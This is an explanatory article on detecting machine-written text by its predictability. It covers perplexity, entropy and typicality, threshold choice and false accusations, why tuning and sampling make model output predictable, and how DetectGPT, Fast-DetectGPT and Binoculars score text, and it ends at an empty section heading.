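# Detecting machine output by its predictability, and what the errors cost people

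## Predictability, perplexity and what counts as typical

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a machine produced a piece of work. Teachers want them to check that students wrote their own assignments, and platforms want them to check that reviews come from actual customers, as Jabarian and Imas note in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by choosing likely continuations of the text so far. Many detectors therefore treat a passage that such a model can predict very easily as evidence that a model wrote it. Some detectors apply versions of this idea to computer code and images.

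"Predictable" has an exact meaning here, and it departs from the everyday one in ways that decide who gets flagged.

### From tokens to perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (2025), Bradley Emi of the detector company Pangram gives the example of "For lunch today, I ate a bowl of", after which "soup" has a high probability and "spiders" a very low one.

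A text generator draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. A detector uses the same probabilities on a finished text, looking up how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. The model that supplies the probabilities is called the reference model. It need not be the model that wrote the text, and often it cannot be, because the companies behind closed models such as ChatGPT do not always release token probabilities.

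The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10. Take the sentence "We ate hot soup." and suppose that a reference model gives its five tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprise |
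|---|---|---|
| We | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| ate | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| hot | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| soup | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five, or 1 in 32,768. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so the log-likelihood of the sentence is −15 and its total surprise 15 bits. Longer texts always have more total surprise, so detectors usually divide by the number of tokens, which here gives 3 bits per token. Perplexity undoes the logarithm: 2³ = 8. On average, the model faced as much uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In general,

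perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ),

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. The base of the logarithm makes no difference as long as the exponential matches it.

If "spiders", with a probability of 1/4,096, replaces "soup" and the rest stays the same, the surprise of that token rises from 2 bits to 12. The average rises to 5 bits, and perplexity quadruples from 8 to 32. Detectors that measure burstiness, meaning how much predictability varies within a document, look for spikes like this.

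In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) scored Czech texts by their average negative log-probability per token under a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each text, where the model has too little context to predict much. Human passages from a corpus of mostly newspapers and magazines averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's continuations of such passages averaged 2.14. Assuming natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 27 and 8.5. Genre affected the score almost as much as authorship did. Human thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, so a cut-off halfway between 3.30 and 2.14 would classify the average abstract as machine-written.

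Spelling mistakes also raise perplexity. When a correctly spelled word spans several tokens, the first is often hard to predict and the rest are easy. Al Ali and colleagues found that in a misspelt word, even the later tokens remain improbable.

### Typical is not the same as most likely

Perplexity measures how surprising a text was, while entropy measures how surprising the next token should be on average, before anyone sees it. Entropy is the sum, over every possible next token, of the token's surprise multiplied by its probability. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the first carries 0.15 bits of surprise and the second 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Al Ali and colleagues use "entropy" for a different quantity, the average surprise of the actual text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Where entropy is close to zero, a predictable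 token is weak evidence of who wrote it, because nearly anyone would have written the same thing.

A biased coin shows how the most likely sequence can differ from a typical one. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with 15.2 bits of surprise. But the entropy of the 100 flips is 46.9 bits, and typical sequences have about that much surprise. In *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his information theory textbook, MacKay (2003) printed fifteen random samples from an equivalent source, and their surprise ranged from about 37 to 66 bits.

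Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so together they come up about 13% of the time. All heads is a single sequence, and it comes up about once in 37,600 attempts.

A sequence is typical when its surprise is close to what the source's entropy predicts. All heads is over-typical because it fits the coin's tendencies too well. If someone claims that this coin produced 100 straight heads, the claim deserves some suspicion, since a two-headed coin would explain the record far better. All tails, at about 332 bits, is under-typical because it is more surprising than expected.

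Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that when a language model scores a long text it generated itself, the average surprise of the tokens approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions. Each token may be more or less surprising than the entropy at that step, but the expected difference is zero, so the differences average out over a long text, however strongly each token depends on the ones before it. In their tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprise stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy.

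They then used Llama to score excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. Both came out over-typical, several standard deviations below the entropy, which for *Alice* was only 0.11 bits per token. The model had memorised the passages. It would still be very unlikely to produce them verbatim by random sampling, just as the coin almost never gives 100 heads. Even if each token had a 99% chance of matching the original, a random sample would diverge from it after roughly 100 tokens.

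The simplest kind of detector attributes a text to a model whenever the text's average surprise falls below a threshold, which Mudireddy and colleagues suggest setting at the entropy plus three standard deviations. By their bound, this rule would miss at most one in nine of Llama's own texts. It would also attribute *Alice* to Llama, because it has no lower limit on surprise. The bound doesn't cover how often human writing falls below the threshold.

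### Predictable to which model?

A text's predictability depends on the reference model used to measure it. A sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails carries 100 bits of surprise if the model is a fair coin and 174 bits if it is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A sequence of 100 heads carries 100 bits under the fair coin but only 15 under the biased one.

For simple sources like these, a long sequence is on average less surprising when scored by the source that produced it than by any other. This favours a detector whose reference model wrote the text. But a model can still score another source's output as more predictable than its own. For example, sequences from a coin that lands heads 95% of the time average about 31 bits when scored by the 90% coin, compared with 47 for the 90% coin's own sequences. Similarly, text by a human writer who is plainer or more formulaic than the reference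 model can score as more predictable than the model's own output.

It is less clear how much detection suffers when the reference model differs from the generator. Mudireddy and colleagues found that a passage by OpenAI's o1 Pro and an article from *Harper's Magazine* were both under-typical for Llama 3.1 8B, so a test for Llama's typical output would not have distinguished them. But they compared only one passage of each kind. Across several hundred Czech texts, Al Ali and colleagues measured an average of 2.13 for GPT-4o and 1.97 for a larger Llama model, both with the small Llama as reference. They attribute the difference to the shared model family, and it is small compared with the gap to human prose from the same corpus. The two findings are compatible, because another company's model can produce text that is too surprising to be Llama's but still less surprising than most of what people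 write.

Training consists largely of adjusting a model to make its training texts more probable, so those texts look predictable afterwards whoever wrote them. Emi gives this as the reason some detectors flag the Declaration of Independence. His company sells a different kind of detector and benefits from the criticism, but theoretical work supports his explanation. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) compares machine-text detection with membership inference, which means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. It proves that the best possible test for both is the ratio of the text's probability under the model to its probability in human writing at large.

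The proof assumes a model of unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly, which no real model does. In experiments with real models, methods that ranked high on one task still tended to rank high on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. A text detector called Binoculars ranked first on both.

A stock phrase is probable both under the model and in human writing, so the two probabilities cancel in the ratio. Perplexity measures only the first. Nobody knows the true probability of a text in human writing, so detectors have to approximate it or do without it.

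### Thresholds and errors

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as machine-made. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of machine texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. With perplexity, texts below the threshold are flagged instead, so raising it has the opposite effect. The share of flags that are wrong depends on both rates and on the proportion of the checked texts that are machine-made.

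A threshold of 0.5 has no common meaning across detectors, because each has its own scale. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates from RAID, a large benchmark for text detectors. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. GLTR, an older tool, flagged 99.3% at 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. *RAID* (2024) therefore recommends that anyone deploying an open detector first calibrate it on the kind of human writing it will be used on.

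*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes how to set the threshold by scoring a collection of human texts, sorting the scores, and choosing a value that only the target share of them exceeds. With 1,000 human texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score from the bottom, and at most ten texts exceed it. The rate can differ on new texts, because other people's writing may score higher than the writing used to set the threshold.

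Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the texts are ranked, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make many false accusations. For example, a detector that gives every human text 0.6 and every machine text 0.9 has an AUROC of 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every human author.

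Moving the threshold would fix that detector, but it does not always help. Suppose that one human text in ten scores above all the machine texts and the other nine score below them all. The AUROC is 0.9, but the detector cannot catch any machine text without also flagging 10% of the human texts, so at a false positive rate of 1% it catches none.

Measured cases fall between these extremes. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, report a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught under 20% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. They used 500 human texts per task, so the 1% threshold depends on only five texts and the exact figure is uncertain, but other data show the same pattern. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested detectors on human texts that language models had rewritten. Fast-DetectGPT reached an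 AUROC of 0.874 and caught 31% at the same 1% rate. On text written directly by a model, it had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983) but caught slightly less (91.2% against 93.5%).

A badly placed threshold can also let machine text through. Jabarian and Imas tested the commercial detector OriginalityAI on passages by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. The detector ranked passages well in every genre, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of Claude's passages while flagging about 0.1% of the human ones. For novel excerpts, the best threshold was 0.0032, where it missed 0.2% of Claude's passages and flagged 0.25% of the human ones. Jabarian and Imas chose that threshold on the same passages they then scored, which a teacher with unlabelled essays cannot do.

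## Why machine output tends to be more predictable than human work

A common explanation, given by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) in *Fast-DetectGPT*, is that a model trained on an enormous body of human text leans towards statistically likely tokens, while an individual writer picks words to express a meaning and has no such bias. But training on human text can't be the whole explanation. If a model's probabilities matched human usage exactly and it drew tokens according to them, it would use unlikely words as often as people do, and its text would be as surprising as theirs.

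In practice, a model's raw output can be less predictable than human writing. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers compared each model's entropy while writing with its average surprise at the human originals. Mudireddy and colleagues proved that a model's surprise at its own long texts approaches its entropy, so the comparison shows whose text is more predictable to that model. Entropy was higher than the surprise at the human text and kept rising as the text grew, which means the machine text was less predictable. The likely cause is that errors accumulate. The model eventually draws a token that was rare in its training data, that token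 becomes part of the context for everything after it, and the text drifts into incoherence.

Larger models drifted almost as badly as smaller ones. At the rate of improvement Cao and colleagues measured for some of the prose, cutting the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Developers use other methods to keep text coherent, and these methods produce much of the predictability that detectors look for.

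### Sampling settings

Before each draw, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls the conversion:

p(token) = exp(score / T) / Σ exp(score′ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already ahead. Suppose that only four tokens could follow "For lunch today, I ate a bowl of", with these invented scores:

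| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 3 | 65.7% | 76.9% |
| rice | 2 | 24.2% | 18.4% |
| pasta | 1 | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| spiders | −1 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The lower temperature makes "spiders" almost five times less likely. Measured with the T = 1 probabilities, the average surprise of the chosen token falls from 1.28 bits to 1.01. As T approaches 0, the model always picks "soup".

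Other rules remove unlikely tokens and rescale the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 would leave "soup" at 73% and "rice" at 27%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Top-p with p = 0.95 would remove only "spiders", as would min-p with a fraction of 0.1. Text generated under these rules loses the occasional very unlikely tokens that human writing contains.

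These rules are standard practice, and Cao and colleagues say they improve quality but reduce diversity. They also affect measurements of the gap. The GPT-4o text in the Czech comparison by Al Ali and colleagues was generated at a temperature of 0.7, which may explain part of the gap they measured. The gap appeared in other genres too. GPT-4o's Wikipedia-style articles had an average surprise of 1.67 per token, compared with 2.4 for real ones, and its news articles had 1.89, compared with 2.82.

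### Training on human preferences

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers (instruction tuning) and usually also training it on people's judgments of which answers are better (preference training). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on examples can end up either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Preference training reduces variety more consistently.

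Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the raters. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and raters may reward an answer for that alone. The test used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, measured how likely each answer was under a base model, and fitted the equation

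reward = true usefulness + α × log-likelihood + noise.

A positive α means that raters favour the more predictable of two equally useful answers. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. However, equally correct answers are not always equally useful. The more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and raters may have favoured it for that reason.

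*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a bias does to a model. Preference training maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the base model. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to

(base-model probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When answers are equally useful, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Since γ is greater than 1, this factor acts like a temperature of 1/γ applied to whole answers. If α and β were both 0.5, γ would be 2, and an answer three times as likely as another under the base model would become nine times as likely. The training therefore favours answers that were already probable under the base model, so the output can also be predictable under a detector's reference model.

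The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick evenly among several options gave the same option in over 94% of calls. In some cases, the favourite's raw score (logit) was more than 14 points above its rival's, making it over a million times likelier at a temperature of 1 and still about 1,100 times likelier at a temperature of 2. Models can still produce more varied output when prompted differently. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

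Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured the effect on predictability directly, with 28 open models. Each model read the beginning of a professional writer's story and wrote the next sentence, then scored both its own sentence and the author's. Sui used T = 1 and no cut-off, so sampling settings can't explain the results. The author's sentences typically carried two to four times as much surprise. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the median ratios of human to machine surprise included these:

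| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |

Tuning widened the gap in most model families but not in Llama 3.1. The gap can widen because the model's own text became more predictable, because human text became harder for the model to predict, or both. Cao and colleagues found both effects in their instruction-tuned models. The largest of these now have too little entropy instead of too much.

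Commercial detectors also respond to instruction tuning. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B continue human passages from their first sentence. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average probability of 96.7% of being human, compared with 30.3% for the instruction-tuned model's. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%. Both detectors were trained on labelled examples, so they may be reacting to features of style other than predictability. Some base-model text can still be detected. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) presents a detector that uses variation in surprise and was 97.33% accurate on text from the base version of OLMo 3 7B.

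### Similarity between models

Bao and colleagues assume that language models share characteristics because they all learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they use this assumption to justify scoring one model's text with another. On text from five older models, their detector's average AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.968 when it scored the text with other models instead of the one that generated it.

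For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured the similarity of the answers, up to a maximum of 1, by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some shared exact wording, such as the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used to advertise a line of phone cases.

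Those figures are less striking when compared with a fairer baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Almost any two answers on the same topic would score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

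Neither study shows that people would vary more than models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers also tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but abandoned them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

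This evidence is also indirect for detection. Embeddings will rate two models' answers as similar when they express the same idea in different words, even if each model assigns a low probability to the other's wording. Shared phrases matter more because they are probable under several models at once.

### Why the gap is not guaranteed

*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) describes a way to estimate the temperature of a finished text. The method finds the value of T at which the total score of the text's actual tokens equals the total expected under the model. Using Qwen3 14B Base, Mikhaylovskiy estimated the temperature of 300 texts from each of nine datasets, most of them human writing. The averages ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. By this measure, human writing is much like a good base model's own output at T = 1, so perplexity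 alone would do little to help a detector tell the two apart.

This fits poorly with Sui's base models, for which human sentences were about twice as surprising as the models' own, even at T = 1. It also seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues, whose base models were less predictable than people. Length explains part of the second conflict, since a model that writes one sentence after a human opening has little time to drift. But without drift, human sentences should be about as surprising as the model's, not twice as surprising. Literary fiction may be unusually hard to predict. A model that scores its own sentences also has an advantage, although Sui reports that a check with a separate scoring model supported the findings.

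Predictability also depends on the kind of model. Diffusion language models fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared one of them, LLaDA, with an ordinary Llama model, both at T = 0. LLaDA's paraphrases had an average perplexity of 44.62, close to the human originals' 43.03, while Llama's averaged 18.37. But when the two models wrote research abstracts, LLaDA's were more predictable than Llama's (17.26 against 25.27), and both were more predictable than human ones.

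### Newer models

Some recent measurements still rely on old machine text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) used 200 samples from M4, a 2023 benchmark, and found an average GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text. The standard deviations were 12.2 and 19.3, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The machine text was harder to compress with gzip, which shortens text by finding repeated strings. One possible reason is that models combine predictable continuations with a wider vocabulary than people use. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also found machine text more predictable, but tested only GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model.

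Sui's results give no sign that the gap is closing from one model generation to the next. Between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the ratio for the instruction-tuned version rose from 3.01 to 3.30 at 7 billion parameters and from 2.32 to 2.99 at 32 billion. Within OLMo 2, instruction tuning widened the gap by 38% in the smallest model but by only 8% in the largest. These are open models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

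The evidence is less direct for the leading closed models, because their token probabilities are often unavailable. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) therefore had to use GPT-2 to score essays from seven models, and notes that detectors built for earlier models often struggle with newer ones. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) asked language models to judge who wrote a text. The judges' average accuracy was 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B and 72.8% on text from the newer Claude Opus 4.7. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% across the generators, so text from recent models remains recognisable. But a judge can use any feature of the writing, so its success doesn't show whether the text is still unusually predictable.

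## How text detectors turn predictability into a verdict

Zero-shot text detectors all start with the probabilities that a reference model gives to each token of a text. The oldest detectors compare the average with a fixed threshold. But subject and genre also affect predictability, so later detectors compare the text's probabilities with those of rewritten versions, those expected from the model's predictions at each step, or those of a shuffled copy.

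### Likelihood and rank

A likelihood detector flags text whose average log-probability is too high or, equivalently, whose perplexity is too low. A rank detector uses only each token's place in the model's list of predictions. If the model's predictions after "I ate a bowl of" are soup, rice, pasta and spiders, in that order, "soup" has rank 1 and "spiders" has rank 4.

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room) shows a human reader the probability and rank of each word, along with the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. The tool relies on the assumption, stated in *GLTR* (2019), that text generators sample in a biased way. A generator forced to pick unlikely words could evade GLTR, but its text would become less coherent.

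A single rare word can dominate a text's average rank. In a 100-token text, one surname at rank 5,000 raises the average by 50. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is only 8.5, so the same surname raises the average log-rank by less than 0.1. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) reports that on the RAID benchmark, rank wrongly flagged 20.8% of human texts, while log-rank wrongly flagged 4.6%.

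Entropy alone is a poor guide because machine text can have higher or lower entropy than human text, depending on the generator. Entropy is higher when the model is less confident about the next word. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that text from the models of the time more often had higher entropy than human text, so they treated high entropy as the sign of a machine. This rule gave an AUROC of 0.57 on news and 0.38 on stories. When Bao and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT's writing, the AUROC was 0.27, which means ChatGPT's text usually had lower entropy than human text.

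All these scores also leave out what the writer was asked to write. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given that request, but a detector is given only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" appear together. Their reference model scored it as more surprising than the average human text, so a likelihood detector would attribute it to a person. Conversely, a person who continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" produces very predictable text.

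### DetectGPT: comparison with rewrites

DetectGPT accounts for unusual topics by checking whether a text is more probable than close variants of itself. The variants keep the same topic, so an unusual topic lowers their probability as well as the original's.

The detector hides random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the words, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. It repeats this about 100 times. The reference model then scores the original and every rewrite, and the detector computes

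score = (log-likelihood of the original − average log-likelihood of the rewrites) / standard deviation of the rewrites' log-likelihoods.

Suppose a passage has a log-likelihood of −250 and its rewrites average −262 with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 12/5 or 2.4, which suggests a machine wrote it. If another passage has a log-likelihood of −310 and its rewrites average −309 with the same standard deviation, its score is −0.2, which suggests a person wrote it. The decision depends on how each passage compares with its own rewrites, not on its likelihood alone.

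Mitchell and colleagues expected rewrites of machine text to be less probable than the original, and rewrites of human text to be either more or less probable. This is likely because T5's replacements are also a machine's choices. The reference model tends to assign them a lower probability than its own choices, but not a consistently lower one than a person's. The method needs a good filling model. Detection was poor when the researchers replaced words at random, since random words make any text less probable.

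The quantity measures curvature. For an ordinary function f, the value at a point minus the average of its values a step h to either side is approximately −½h²f″(x), which is large and positive at a sharp peak. DetectGPT similarly compares a text with slightly changed versions of it. Small changes tend to make machine text less probable, but this doesn't mean it is the most probable text overall.

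In 2023 this was a large improvement. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.81 for the best earlier score to 0.95. But DetectGPT is slow because the reference model has to process each rewrite separately. In a test by Bao and colleagues, it took about 22 hours for a job that their own method finished in 4 minutes. DetectGPT also still misclassified the capybara passage, which scored 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17.

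### Fast-DetectGPT: comparison with the model's expectations

Fast-DetectGPT, the method of Bao and colleagues, doesn't rewrite the text. At each position it keeps the preceding words fixed and compares the actual token with all the tokens that the model could have chosen there. A single pass through the text provides every probability it needs. The score is

score = (log p(text) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the log-likelihood that the model expects, given the preceding words at each position, and σ is the standard deviation around that expectation. For position j, with the sum running over the vocabulary,

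μⱼ = Σ p(v) log p(v) and σⱼ² = Σ p(v) (log p(v))² − μⱼ².

The detector sums the μⱼ to get μ, and takes the square root of the sum of the σⱼ² to get σ. Since −μ is the total entropy, the numerator is the text's entropy minus its surprise. A positive score therefore means the text is over-typical.

Take a position with three options, of probability 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, μ is −0.80 and σ is 0.70, which gives these scores:

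| Option | Probability | Log-probability | Minus the expected value | Divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.45 | +0.63 |
| Second | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.81 | −1.15 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.50 | −2.13 |

A writer who takes the first option scores 0.63 for that one token. If the writer does so at 100 such positions, the numerator is 44.5, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, to 7.03, so the score is 6.3. Any constant tendency towards likely tokens therefore raises the score more in a longer text, and a threshold that suits short texts may not suit long ones.

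The subtraction solves most of the capybara problem. If a position is hard to predict, μ is low there too, so an unlikely word lowers the score only slightly. Bao and colleagues found that correcting for entropy reduced the standard deviation of individual tokens' log-probabilities in ChatGPT's news articles from 2.19 to 1.63. They attribute most of their improvement over DetectGPT to this step and a smaller part to the division by σ.

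### What a score of zero means

Now suppose that the model itself writes the text, sampling at temperature 1 without removing any options. It takes the first option 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, so its average score per token is

0.7 × 0.63 − 0.2 × 1.15 − 0.1 × 2.13,

which is zero apart from rounding. The same holds at every other position, as the proof by Mudireddy and colleagues implies. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, note that the scores of such text also have a variance of about 1.

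In Bao and colleagues' tests on news articles, however, machine passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0. The human figure is plausible because it means that people's word choices were about as surprising as the model's probabilities predicted, much as Mikhaylovskiy found when he estimated the temperature of human writing. But a machine average of 3 cannot come from free sampling at temperature 1 when the generator is also the reference model. Either something pushed the generator towards likelier tokens, or a different model supplied the probabilities.

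A modest drop in temperature is enough to raise the score. At a temperature of 0.7, the three options in the example have probabilities of 81%, 14% and 5%. If the detector still uses the original probabilities, 100 such tokens score 2.5 on average. Fast-DetectGPT therefore responds to the sampling settings and tuning that make text over-typical. It cannot recognise a machine that samples exactly as the reference model predicts, and it cannot distinguish machine text from human text with the same score.

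Zhou and colleagues prove that human text scores no higher on average than the model's own text, but only in the limit as the temperature approaches 0. There the model always picks the most probable token, so a human writer can match its choices but never pick a more probable one. The proof doesn't cover the temperatures people use, where the evidence for the detector comes from experiments.

The formula resembles a standard statistical test, but its mean and variance describe text sampled from the model, not human writing. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that only one person in 740 would have written such a text, even though a result of 3 or more in a standard test would arise by chance about once in 740 cases. As Zhou and colleagues point out, Fast-DetectGPT doesn't control the false positive rate, so its user has to set the threshold on real human texts.

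The same is true of AdaDetectGPT, a later version that Zhou and colleagues describe. It passes each log-probability through a curve before applying the formula, and learns the curve's shape by maximising the AUROC on example texts. It can therefore give more weight to the differences that best distinguish human from machine text, but it needs training data.

### Binoculars: a ratio of two models' surprise

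Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, also compares the surprise of a text with an expected value, but it takes the two from different models and divides instead of subtracting. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, define it as

score = surprise of the actual tokens under model A / surprise that model A would expect if model B chose each token.

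The denominator is called the cross-perplexity, although the formula uses its logarithm. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The two models need the same vocabulary and should be closely related. The usual choice is a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

Suppose both models give the three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Always taking the first option scores 0.44, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 scores 0.78, and sampling freely, at a temperature of 1, scores 1. Hans and colleagues set their threshold at 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the capybara passage, which scored 0.73, as machine-written. Human texts averaged around 1, which is also what text sampled freely from model B would score, so Binoculars, like Fast-DetectGPT, tends to miss such text.

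Random sequences of tokens scored about 1.35, even further from the machine range than human writing is. Memorised text can still score as machine-written, as the US Constitution did at 0.76.

Hans and colleagues reported in 2024 that Binoculars detected over 90% of texts from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT while flagging 0.01% of human ones. That result covers only a few kinds of text.

Dubois and colleagues later tested how much such results depend on the generator's settings. They had Llama 3.2 3B write texts under 37 settings and used the same model, together with its instruction-tuned version, for detection. These are favourable conditions, because nobody usually knows which model wrote a suspicious text. Human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. The table shows some of the results for machine texts:

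| Setting | Average perplexity | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.942 | 0.992 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.890 | 0.973 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.873 | 0.945 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.756 | 0.636 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.6 | 0.444 | 0.071 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.369 | 0.020 |

Both detectors work well when the settings make text more predictable and fail when they make it less predictable. At an AUROC of 0.02, the detector rates the human text as more machine-like than the machine text in 98% of comparisons. Dubois and colleagues note that adding a second threshold for texts that are too surprising could fix Binoculars. It wouldn't fix Fast-DetectGPT when a repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, because its scores for human and machine texts then overlap almost completely. The high-temperature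 texts matter less in practice, since a reader would notice that many of them are nonsense.

Binoculars did somewhat better than Fast-DetectGPT at most ordinary settings. Dubois and colleagues suggest that this is because Binoculars calculates the expected surprise exactly, while their version of Fast-DetectGPT estimates it from random samples. But Bao and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between an exact calculation and an estimate from 10,000 samples, so this explanation would work only if Dubois and colleagues used far fewer. Text length may also contribute. Doubling a text's length raises a positive Fast-DetectGPT score by about 40% but leaves the expected Binoculars ratio about the same, so Fast-DetectGPT scores are harder to compare across texts of different lengths.

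### Variation within a text

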